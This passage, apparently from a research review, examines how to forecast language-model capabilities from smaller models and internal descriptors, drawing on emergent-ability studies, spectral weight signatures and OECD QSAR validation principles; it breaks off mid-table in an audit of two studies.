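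Another of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. But Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, did better than chance once it reached 540 billion parameters, so extending the flat trend would have given the wrong forecast.

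Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule creates such jumps. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability

accuracy = p^L.

Suppose the probability of getting each digit right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 over three model sizes. Accuracy on five-digit answers then goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden improvement, but the expected number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

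When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the jumps disappeared. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the original scoring rule. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved at model sizes where accuracy was still flat, but this did not tell them when accuracy would rise. The scoring rule also doesn't explain every jump. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still found jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they scored models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer.

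Later work suggests that chance differences between training runs explain some of the remaining jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that had not. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous error measure.

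Suppose successful runs score 80% and failed runs score 0%, and the chance of success at four model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score rises gradually, from 8% to 24%, 48% and 72%. But the most likely score for a single run is 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%, so a researcher who trains one model at each size will probably see a jump. In the addition experiment, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually, except between two and three layers, when success first became possible.

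Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in a language model. They gave the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B new random weights, then continued training the model with 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, some models scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the main difference was whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. A version three times as large consistently scored around 25% or higher.

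Scoring rules therefore explain many of the published jumps, but some individual training runs really go from failure to success between one model size and the next. A forecaster can at best estimate the probability that a larger model will have such an ability. It is unclear how often this applies to leading models, which developers usually train only once.

### Finding a signal in models that score near zero

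Researchers have found several ways to get useful information from small models even when all of them score near zero.

Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning, which makes an ability appear in weaker models. They fine-tuned each model on different amounts of task data and fitted

E(D) = k(log D)^α + c,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E(D) is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, and k, α and c are constants. To predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

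They fitted the equation to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the correct loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, forecasts succeeded with up to 4.3 times less compute than a model needed to acquire the ability. The reduction was up to 3.9 times on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and about 2 times on the other two benchmarks. The method also correctly predicted that a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different data, would acquire the MMLU ability at a higher loss than the first.

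A tolerance of 0.1 nats is fairly large compared with these leads. Snell and colleagues also predicted when Llama 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems. They put that point 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. On that curve, an error of 0.1 nats would change the required size by more than a factor of two. No one can check the forecast, because Meta did not train a Llama 2 model of that size.

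Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, used repeated sampling instead. They let a model try each question up to 100,000 times and stopped once it had produced one or two correct answers. This can detect success rates as low as one in 100,000. They then fitted

−ln P = cN^(−α),

where P is the success rate and N is the number of parameters. If P is 0.01% at half a billion parameters and 0.1% at one billion, −ln P has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. Another quarter off for each doubling gives 0.56% at two billion and 2.1% at four billion. An ordinary test of 100 questions would probably have recorded zero for both of the original models.

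Researchers used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. In one version, they fitted a curve to the average over all questions. In the other, they fitted a curve to each question separately and used the loss to help fit the hard ones.

| Task | Actual | Predicted from the average | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
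| Programming, models trained on code and other text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize the first programming result, where the question-by-question forecast was off by only 0.05% of the actual rate. On the emoji task, it was off by 19%, and the simpler method did better. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because random guessing hides the small improvements the method is meant to detect.

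It also failed to give a usable curve for some abilities. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from the prompt, success rates exceeded the equation's predictions by a growing margin as models got larger. Hu and colleagues show that this could happen if a model has two mechanisms for the same task and the second improves more quickly with size. Small models would rely mostly on the first mechanism, so forecasts based on their scores would be too low for larger models that rely mostly on the second.

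The longest successful extrapolation comes from giving small models hints. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed models part of a worked solution or let a stronger model influence each token they chose. They varied the amount of help, H, and found that accuracy rose smoothly with it, even for models that scored near zero unaided. More help had much the same effect as more compute, so they predicted accuracy with an S-shaped curve that depends on the sum

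β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂ H + β₃.

If 0.2 units of help raise a model's score as much as a tenfold increase in training compute does, we can predict larger models' scores from smaller ones. For example, if a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs scores 25% at H = 0.6, a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs should score 25% without help.

The method was tested on Delphi, a series of models built with one recipe at twelve levels of compute. The models below 10²² FLOPs solved at most about 2% of GSM8K problems. A forecast based only on models with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs came within 3 percentage points of the 10²³-FLOP model's actual score of 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

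The number of random seeds mattered here too. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with several seeds at most levels of compute, compared with 10.2 points with only the original seeds, usually one per level.

These results provide little evidence about false alarms, where the method predicts success but the model fails. Van Adrichem and colleagues left out of their main results any combination of family and benchmark on which every model scored zero, because they considered the prediction trivial. But a forecaster doesn't know in advance that the largest model will fail. Including these cases would test for false alarms, as the blocked runs did in Howe's experiments. The method also needs worked solutions, which may be hard to get for tasks that no one can yet do well.

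All of these methods are behavioural. Although fine-tuning changes a model's weights and some hints use its output probabilities, the forecasts depend only on how models respond to questions, not on any descriptor computed from weights or activations.

### Which structures recur across sizes

To forecast larger models from smaller ones, a descriptor of internal structure has to mean the same thing at every model size. Some circuits, such as induction heads, do appear in both small and large models.

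Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, linked such circuits to the variation between seeds. They tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. By the end of training, all the models at the two largest sizes could continue a repeated sequence, but some smaller ones could not. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

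In each case Baherwani and colleagues examined, the ability appeared when several attention heads learned relevant patterns, such as attending to the previous token. They then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the checkpoint before it. This restored most of the missing performance, which is good evidence that the attention patterns were what the earlier checkpoint lacked. It is not a forecast, because the patterns came from a model that already had the ability.

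General measures of activations are harder to compare across models. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) gave the same texts to ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Picozzi measured the distance between each model's responses to every pair of texts, then checked how similarly the models ranked the pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for distances between next-token predictions but 0.62 for distances between activations in the middle layers.

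Part of the reason is that a network can store the same information in different coordinates without changing its output, so a descriptor that depends on those coordinates may differ between two models that behave identically. Structure recurred most consistently in the models' predictions, which researchers can measure without looking inside the models.

### Skills as discrete units

In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation for why the overall loss falls smoothly even if circuits form suddenly. In their account, a model learns many separate skills, each all at once, starting with the ones that are most often useful. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). After a model has learned the first n skills, the loss from the missing ones is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If α is 0.5, a model with four times as many skills has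 half as much of this loss. The total loss from missing skills follows a smooth power law because each new skill lowers it by only a small step.

Baherwani and colleagues observed such steps in an artificial task made up of 16 rules. The loss fell in sudden drops, each occurring when the network learned one rule. The order in which it learned the rules varied between seeds, which is compatible with the theory because every rule was equally common.

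If the theory is right, a smooth loss curve is a poor guide to any particular skill. A forecaster would also need to know where the skill comes in the order, which depends on how often the skill is needed in the training data. Researchers can estimate this frequency for a circuit that copies repeated text by counting repetitions, but it isn't clear which skills to count for an ability such as planning a cyberattack.

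### Extrapolating internal measures to Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues tracked four internal measures in small models and predicted their values for a larger one, Steerling-8B. The measures describe a module that expresses the model's internal state in terms of more than 33,000 named concepts and a larger set of unnamed ones that it learns for itself. One forecast used total compute, and the other used the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately.

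| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of the output explained by concepts (maximum 1) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts and their words (maximum 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

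Three of the four forecasts from compute were close, and on the fourth, overlap, the model did better than predicted. The equation with separate terms fitted the small models much better, with an R² of 0.88 to 0.94 compared with 0.50 to 0.75, but as with the chemists' equations, a better fit did not guarantee better predictions. Its forecasts were worse for two of the measures, and for overlap it missed by more, in the opposite direction.

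The close forecasts are also less impressive for measures with a fixed limit, because a value already near its limit can't change much. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only about 4% in Steerling-8B, so some of the trend may reflect its shrinking share of the network.

More importantly, all four measures describe the model's representations, not its capabilities. A model could detect every concept in a chemistry text and still be unable to plan a synthesis. Madsen and colleagues did not use the measures to predict benchmark scores and can't compute them for ordinary language models, which lack the module.

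None of the studies described so far fits an internal descriptor on small models and then tests the resulting capability forecast on a larger model left out of the fit. Bae and colleagues made predictions for new models, but they computed the descriptors from those models' own weights. To forecast the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, a researcher would have to extrapolate the descriptor and then convert it into a score, and both steps could introduce error.

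The Delphi models would suit such a test because they share one recipe, cover a wide range of compute and include several seeds at most compute levels. The descriptor would have to improve on forecasts from hints, which were already accurate to within a few points. It might have a better chance on tasks like the five on which Hu and colleagues found accelerating success rates. If a second mechanism causes the acceleration, it might be visible inside small models before it much affects their answers. Hu and colleagues inferred the two mechanisms from the shape of the curve and did not look for them in the networks.

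## Where a prediction about a model stops being reliable

A predictor of capabilities, like a predictor of toxicity, needs an applicability domain because its average error is a poor guide to its error on an unusual case. The chemists' methods for setting a domain need only a table of descriptors, so researchers could also use them for networks. The following example illustrates how, but it is not a published result.

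### A domain based on model size

Suppose a researcher predicts a benchmark score from the logarithm of a model's size, using eight models with 0.07, 0.16, 0.41, 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, the sizes of the Pythia models. Their base-10 logarithms have a mean of 0.022, and the squared deviations add up to 4.20. For a model with N billion parameters, the leverage is then

h = 1/8 + (log₁₀ N − 0.022)² / 4.20.

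The equation has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, so the cut-off is 3 × 2/8 = 0.75. The last column of the table gives √(1 + h), the typical error as a multiple of the measurement noise, assuming the true relationship is a straight line.

| Parameters | Leverage | Inside the domain? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.21 | Yes | 1.10 |
| 12 billion | 0.39 | Yes | 1.18 |
| 30 billion | 0.63 | Yes | 1.28 |
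| 70 billion | 0.92 | No | 1.38 |

The upper limit is about 44 billion parameters, almost four times the size of the largest model in the fit. The expected error for the 70-billion-parameter model is only 8% higher than for the 30-billion-parameter one. Leverage accounts for uncertainty in the slope, but not for the possibility that the trend changes.

A prediction can fail even for a model inside its domain of applicability, as GPT-3's jump in arithmetic at 13 billion parameters shows. For a line fitted to the six smaller GPT-3 models, the 13-billion-parameter model has a leverage of about 0.84, below the cut-off of 1, so it counts as inside the domain. Yet the line would have predicted a score near zero. If a larger model uses a mechanism that the smaller ones lack, a check based only on model size cannot detect it.

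A prediction from size also leaves out how the model was trained. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models 56 Python calls to complete by setting one particular parameter. Qwen3-32B succeeded on 17.9% of them and Gemma-4-31B on none. In the example above, their leverages would be 0.65 and 0.64. The Gemma model was instruction-tuned, so it may have failed because of the answer format rather than a lack of knowledge, but a prediction from size would have been wrong either way.

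Adding the recipe as a descriptor doesn't solve this problem if all eight models share one recipe, because that column of the table is then constant, XᵀX has no inverse, and the researcher can't calculate leverage. A bounding box is crude, but it handles this case better because it rejects any recipe outside the range of the training models, which here means any other recipe.

A nearest-neighbour rule could use the similarity between spectral tables, but the threshold would be hard to choose. In Zhang and colleagues' data, Llama-2-7b has a similarity of 0.92 to the original Llama-7b, which Meta pretrained separately, and 0.89 to a copy of itself with 30% of the weights removed. A threshold of 0.9 would reject the pruned copy but accept both the separate model and the copy that heavy noise had very probably ruined.

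### Large gains with an unchanged spectrum

Two models can have nearly identical descriptors but very different abilities, the network equivalent of an activity cliff. Reinforcement learning can produce such pairs, particularly when a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones.

A weight matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the output directions they map to, and Σ contains the singular values. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples only its first input, while the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 3) triples only its second. Both have singular values of 3 and 1, so they have the same tail index, which depends only on the singular values.

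In *ISO*, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to solve mathematics problems while holding Σ at its original values in all 252 projection matrices, so that only the directions in U and V could change. The model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.58% to 46.98%, slightly more than the 44.82% from ordinary training with the AdamW optimizer.

These are the same seven types of matrix that make up a spectral table, so the table must be the same before and after training, apart from rounding. This follows from Zhu and colleagues' method, though they did not calculate the table. Any predictor that uses only the table gives both models the same score, so it must be wrong by at least 15.7 points for one of them. The model's size didn't change either, so its leverage in the example above is 0.21 both times.

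Ordinary reinforcement learning hardly changes the singular values, even though it doesn't hold them fixed. Zhu and colleagues compared two public models derived from Qwen2.5-14B. Reinforcement learning had changed the singular values by about 0.0006% of the size of the original matrix, while supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers had changed them by about 1% for most types of matrix and up to 40% for one. When they restored another model's original singular values after reinforcement learning, the model kept most of its gains. Training only the singular values brought limited improvement.

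Part of the explanation is geometric. A matrix with 2,048 rows and columns can undergo small changes in about 4.2 million independent ways, only 2,048 of which affect the singular values. A spectral descriptor is therefore insensitive to most small changes in the weights. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning altered the singular values about as much as a random change of the same size would, but the supervised fine-tuning they examined altered them far more than a random change would.

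### What a spectral signature can register

Zhang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.99 between three models trained with reinforcement learning and their base models. An earlier study of how training changes weights, *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), included two of the three. It found that 52.5% of the stored weights were unchanged in Archer-Code-1.5B and 61.7% in Polaris-7B-Preview. Across all the models in that study, the unchanged share was 36–92% after reinforcement learning and 0.6–19% after supervised fine-tuning. Some of the "unchanged" weights had probably moved by amounts too small for the 16-bit storage format to record.

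Such training can improve a model's scores substantially. Archer2.0, a coding model from the same series and base as Archer-Code-1.5B, scored 26.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, while the base scored 16.8%. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Archer2.0 scored 42.1% and the base 30.9%. We can infer where such a model came from when the similarity is 0.99, but not whether it has made gains like these.

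The signature can still reflect gains from some post-training, as it does for fine-tuned Llama models, perhaps because supervised fine-tuning changes the singular values more. Zhang and colleagues also tracked the signature during a pretraining run and found that its overall shape settled after step 16,000. If the model kept improving after that, as models in long runs usually do, much of the improvement would not have shown up in the signature.

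*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* gives the clearest example of how little needs to change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, totaling 26 bytes, and fixed random matrices to spread them across the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters. However, the starting scores came from another group's tests, so some of the increase may be due to the test setup.

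The gain on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, is quite uncertain because the paper reports two scores for the untrained model, 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table. Training 13 parameters raised the score to about 91% or 92%, a gain of either about 15 points or less than four. The table also lists 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, so the text may have used that version's score by mistake.

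Twenty-six bytes can't hold much mathematics, so most of the ability must already have been in the model, and the training made it more likely to appear. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this, finding that short training runs mainly teach a model to present answers in the required format. But another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient scoring, so longer training also added some reasoning ability.

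These small changes therefore differ somewhat from an activity cliff in chemistry, where the weaker molecule has no hidden potency. A spectral signature may be poor at predicting a model's present score but better at predicting what the model could do after a little more training. To test this, researchers would have to give every model the same post-training and then fit the signature to the resulting scores.

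The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect on capability. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (2026) reports that a projection using only 1–10% of the pretrained matrices' spectral rank preserved reinforcement learning's full gains on AIME problems, so most of the change to the weights was unnecessary for those scores.

Activations may reveal more than spectra do. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model and fitted a model of how its activations switch between distinct states. In the first quarter of training, the effective number of states rose from two to nine on one mathematics benchmark, but only from five to six on another. Because this was supervised training, which also tends to change spectra, the result doesn't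 show that activations would reveal effects of reinforcement learning that spectra miss. The measure also depends on the questions the model is working on, so the domain of any prediction based on it would have to include those questions.

### Estimating in advance what a model can absorb

*In-Cell Learning* documents a different kind of cliff and gives an unusually frank account of its failed predictions. Liu and colleagues worked with compressed models that store each weight as one of 16 codes, plus a scale shared by a block of weights. Many slightly different values round to the same code. Their method stores new knowledge in these small differences, so rounding the updated weights reproduces the published file exactly.

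Qwen3-1.7B's recall of a set of 291 facts rose from 1.4% to 94.3% after an update that left every code unchanged. The update is stored in a separate file, which the operator applies before running the model. A descriptor computed from the published file would therefore be identical before and after the update, though one computed from the weights in use could differ.

Before writing new knowledge into a model, Liu and colleagues also tried to estimate how much it would absorb, which is a narrower question than predicting capabilities in general. Two of their four estimators failed.

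| Estimator | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance to the model's outputs | Sensitivity of the outputs to each weight | Too low by up to 383 times |
| Information limit | Number of bits in the update | Too high by about five orders of magnitude |
| Remaining room | Share of the rounding intervals left after each update | Fairly steady at 78–85% per update in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, less so in an 8-billion one |
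| Prior accuracy | A few hundred test questions | Separated seven successful updates from one that added little |

They conclude that nothing read from the released file alone worked. The scan of prior accuracy tests the model's behaviour, and takes minutes where training takes hours. They tested whether Qwen3-4B-Base could pick out the correct way to call functions from eight Python libraries, then taught it each library separately. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.7 points (standard deviation 1.0) for the seven libraries where it started below 28%, but by only 2.7 points for the eighth, where it started at 31.1%. The training loss fell normally for the eighth library too, so watching the training would not have revealed the problem.

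The 28% threshold is based on a single library, and Liu and colleagues chose it after seeing the results. Another library's starting score was 9.5% on one graphics card and 14.3% on another, a difference larger than the small gain. Liu and colleagues reject a common ceiling, but the five libraries that started above 20% all finished between 33% and 36%, so a limit near that level could also explain the result. The scan needs a test on new libraries with the threshold fixed beforehand.

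In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues found that a more flexible way of writing into the same rounding intervals stored 2.4 to 3.5 times as much. The amount a model can learn therefore depends on the training method as well as the file, so no formula based on the file alone could be right for both methods. A file may still contain some useful information, since two failed estimators don't prove otherwise.

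### The same weights with different scores

The outcome being predicted can also change while the weights stay the same, as it did for GPT-4o when a single character in the prompt changed. *In-Cell Learning* and *ISO* show that tools, scoring rules and repeated attempts can have similar effects.

| Model and task | One way of testing | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2,000 obscure facts | From memory: 15.7% | With one retrieved sentence: 97.1% |
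| Qwen3-4B, parameter names from a newly taught library | Writing the call: 1.1% | Ranking possible names: 37.9% (chance is 10.6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2024 | All four attempts right: 12.4% | At least one of four right: 54.5% |

The retrieval result depends on the search tool as well as the model. When Liu and colleagues placed each fact inside a longer passage, the score with one retrieved passage fell to 63.4% with keyword search and 31.5% with a search based on meaning. Retrieval can also lower a model's score. After Liu and colleagues taught Qwen3-1.7B the facts directly, it answered 81.7% of the questions correctly from memory but only 78.5% when keyword search added a passage, because wrong passages sometimes caused it to miss questions it could answer from memory.

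The limit on thinking time is also part of how the predicted outcome is defined. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer in their mathematics tests. A lower limit would cut off any solution that exceeded it, and the model would lose those points without any change in its weights.

Fine-tuning is a borderline case. It changes the weights, but a developer who asks what other people could do with a released model has to include light fine-tuning in the test. The 13-number experiment suggests that such fine-tuning can change the released model's score considerably.

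A predictor fitted to scores without tools has not been tested on the same model with a search engine. It might still work if scores with and without tools rise and fall together, but the researcher would have to measure that first.

### Where the comparison with chemistry is weak

Chemical data sets can include thousands of compounds with many different cores. Public language models come from far fewer independent sources. Zhang and colleagues' test of ancestry, for example, used 128 models derived from eight bases, or 16 per base on average. If differences between bases accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, the 128 models would estimate an average score about as precisely as

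128 / (1 + 15 × 0.9) ≈ 9

independent models. Counting all 128 as independent would make leverage and density look far more reassuring than they should, in addition to the problem of relatives on both sides of a random split.

Eight model families are too few to compute a 90% conformal prediction interval for a model from a new family. With one test error from each family, sorted from smallest to largest, the interval's half-width is the error with rank 0.9 × (8 + 1) = 8.1, rounded up to nine, and there is no ninth error. The calculation needs at least nine families that were not used to fit the predictor, and with exactly nine, the half-width is the largest error. The method also assumes that the new family resembles a random draw from the same source as the old ones, which is doubtful when developers keep changing how they build models.

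Very different weights can also compute the same function, as when a researcher reorders a network's hidden units. Molecules don't pose this problem, because renumbering their atoms only changes the notation and standard descriptors ignore it. When Zhang and colleagues tested such a reordering of a network, comparing the new weights directly with the originals gave a similarity of zero, while the spectral similarity remained 1. A domain based on raw weights could therefore exclude a network that behaves identically to one in the training set.

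Spectral descriptors avoid this problem because singular values stay the same under any rotation of a matrix's input and output directions. But some of these rotations change what the network does, and training with fixed singular values changes a network only through such rotations. The tail index is therefore stable under harmless reordering, but it also does not reflect the gains in *ISO*.

Researchers can isolate a single property more easily in a network than in a molecule. A chemist who replaces a substituent to raise log P usually changes the molecule's size and electronic properties as well. Zhu and colleagues could restore a network's original singular values without changing its directions, then test what had been lost. Researchers can also train networks in which an ability can't form, which is how Howe discovered that a precursor could produce false alarms. With enough such controls,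 researchers could measure where a predictor fails instead of inferring it from distance.

The computing time required limits how far this can go. The savings that Zhu and colleagues report imply that one ordinary post-training run on their 4-billion-parameter model took about 365 hours on 16 graphics processors, not counting pretraining.

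## Validation standards for capability predictions

Chemists can't find every way a prediction might fail either, so regulators ask for certain information about a model before they consider using it. In March 2002, scientists at a chemical-industry workshop in Setúbal, Portugal, proposed principles for judging QSAR models. An expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, tested them in eleven case studies and revised them. Member countries adopted the resulting five principles in November 2004.

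### The five OECD principles

The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) call for a defined endpoint, because laboratories using different protocols can get different values for what seems to be the same property. The explanatory notes give the example of the no-observed-effect level, roughly the highest dose at which a study finds no effect. Regulators require it, but it doesn't refer to a specific effect in a specific organ. Similarly, an MMLU score comes from a well-known test but doesn't measure one specific ability.

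An unambiguous algorithm lets outsiders check the model's performance. The domain must be stated because every QSAR model is a simplification that works only for some structures, properties and mechanisms. Under the fourth principle, developers should report fit and robustness, measured on the training compounds, and predictivity, measured separately on new compounds. Under the fifth, they should give a mechanistic interpretation if possible.

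None of the principles sets a threshold for acceptance. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship [(Q)SAR] Models* (2007) leaves acceptance criteria to the authorities in each country. It defines validation as establishing a method's reliability and relevance for a particular purpose, so a model can be valid for one use and not another.

The table translates the principles into requirements for capability predictions. The translation is an analogy, not an OECD standard.

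| OECD principle | Requirement for a capability prediction |
|---|---|
| Defined endpoint | Name the task, prompt format, tools, number of attempts, scoring rule and any fine-tuning allowed |
| Unambiguous algorithm | Publish the code that turns weights or activations into a prediction, or let outside evaluators run it |
| Defined domain | State which sizes, recipes and model families the predictor covers, with a rule for rejecting other models |
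| Fit, robustness and predictivity | Report errors on the models used to build the predictor separately from errors on new families |
| Mechanistic interpretation, if possible | Explain why the descriptor should be related to the ability, and say whether the explanation came before or after the results |

### Judging a single prediction

Regulators learned from experience that a valid model can still make unacceptable predictions, so the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) adds four conditions for each prediction: the input must be correct, the substance must be inside the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the decision.

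To judge reliability, assessors check how accurate the model's predictions are for similar substances, preferably ones outside its training set. They also check whether independent models agree, though agreement adds little if the models share a weakness. They rate the uncertainty of each point as low, medium or high, and treat missing documentation as high uncertainty unless there is a good reason for the gap. The most critical points carry the most weight in the overall rating.

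Suppose a developer wants to predict the MMLU score of a new fine-tuned model from its spectral table. The developer first has to make sure that the table was computed from the weights it will release, including any separate file of fine-tuning changes. It should not rely only on the predictor's average error over the whole reference collection, so it then checks whether the collection contains similar models and how large the errors were for them.

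The last condition depends on the decision. Suppose the developer plans to run an expensive set of tests on any model that scores at least 60, and the 90% interval is plus or minus 4 points. A prediction of 52 is precise enough to decide against running the tests, but a prediction of 58 is not, because its interval runs from 54 to 62. The OECD calls this property *decidability*. In its example, a model predicts with high uncertainty that 0.09 milligrams of a substance will dissolve in a litre of water, when the regulatory threshold is 0.10.

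Predictions that a substance is harmless need particular care if the model works by checking for known toxic fragments, since its training data may not have covered the relevant fragment. Searching a network for known circuits has the same weakness, because the network may perform the task with a circuit nobody has described. For example, about a third of Li and colleagues' networks that followed the nesting rule had no bracket-tracking head.

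Under the framework, if a company doesn't fully disclose its algorithm, assessors can still check that a prediction is reproducible by running the software themselves, and some authorities may accept this check. An AI developer that keeps its weights private could similarly let outside evaluators run the descriptor code on those weights.

The framework gives no advice on how to measure external predictivity. Some of the experts wanted such guidance, but the group left it out because scientists don't agree on a method.

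### What the data set allows a predictor to claim

*Defining the Data set Defines the QSAR Claim* (Nael, Alakonda and Elokely, 2026) argues that many QSAR claims depend on decisions researchers make before fitting a model and rarely document. Researchers have to decide which database records describe the same molecule, which measurements to combine and which compounds to hold back.

Combining different kinds of measurements can change what the model predicts. Some assays measure how tightly a compound binds to a receptor, while others measure how it affects the receptor. A compound that activates the receptor and one that blocks it can bind equally well, so binding data can't distinguish them. If researchers pool both kinds of measurements under one label, the model predicts a mixture that corresponds to no single property.

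Nael and colleagues propose that researchers publish a *data set contract* with each study. The contract would include code that rebuilds the data set from the raw records, rules for identifying molecules, and the source of each measurement. It would also include several ways of splitting the data, each labelled with the kind of prediction it tests, and figures showing how similar the training and test compounds are. Researchers could choose their own rules, but journals would reject papers that did not state them.

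Researchers assembling a collection of language models have to decide whether a compressed copy counts as a separate model, which family a merger of two models belongs to, and whether to mix leaderboard scores with scores that developers report. How they then split the collection between training and testing determines whether they can claim anything about unfamiliar families.

### Additional requirements for networks

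The network studies suggest several requirements that the OECD principles omit or only imply. Researchers should hold out whole model families and report the number of families as well as the number of models. They should also compare their predictor with simple alternatives, such as parameter count, training loss and the average score of the model's family. Effective rank, for example, looked useful in Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments until they accounted for the training settings.

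Anyone who searches through many descriptors should also scramble the outcomes and repeat the whole search. A common rule of thumb, included in the OECD guidance, calls for at least five cases for each descriptor in the final equation, but it doesn't count the descriptors that the researcher tried and dropped. Kubinyi fitted equations with up to four descriptors to 21 compounds. Every equation satisfied the rule, yet most predicted new compounds less accurately than a constant guess would.

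Testing forecasts made during training also requires blocked runs. Howe distinguishes these from runs that stopped too early, in which the ability might have appeared with more training. Counting an alarm in such a run as false could penalize a good forecaster.

Three blocked runs are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. If none of them sets off an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, a researcher would need 59 blocked runs without a false alarm.

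The predicted event needs a fixed definition. In an analysis of public models, Howe first counted an ability as present once a run reached half its own maximum score. One unusual value late in training distorted the maximum and made the definition unreliable, so Howe switched to a fixed level. Researchers should also report both lead time and correlation, as Howe's comparison with training loss showed. They should report the width and measured coverage of their intervals, because a very wide interval can cover every event and still be useless.

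Finally, researchers should fix the forecasting rule before the data exist and publish the failures. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) is a good example, although its forecasts came from the researchers' own expectations rather than from internal descriptors. Before training networks on 30 tasks, the researchers wrote down what they expected, with odds. Of 213 forecasts, 110 came true and 75 did not. The researchers could not score the other 28 because the experiment never ran or the forecast became void.

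Researchers gave 80% odds that the score on a depth-first search task would be between 70 and 80. It was 69.29, and they counted the forecast as a miss. The record also shows which forecasts they added after a run had started. Because the odds are public, readers can check whether forecasts with 80% odds came true about 80% of the time.

### An audit of two studies

The table applies these requirements to Zhang and colleagues' survey of 499 language models and Howe's forecasts of induction.

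| Requirement | Survey of 499 models | Forecasts of induction |
|---|---|---|
| Defined endpoint | Partly: four benchmarks from one leaderboard, but no prompt settings | Yes: a fixed score at two consecutive evaluations |
| Unambiguous algorithm | Yes: formula and code are public | Yes: rules and code are public |
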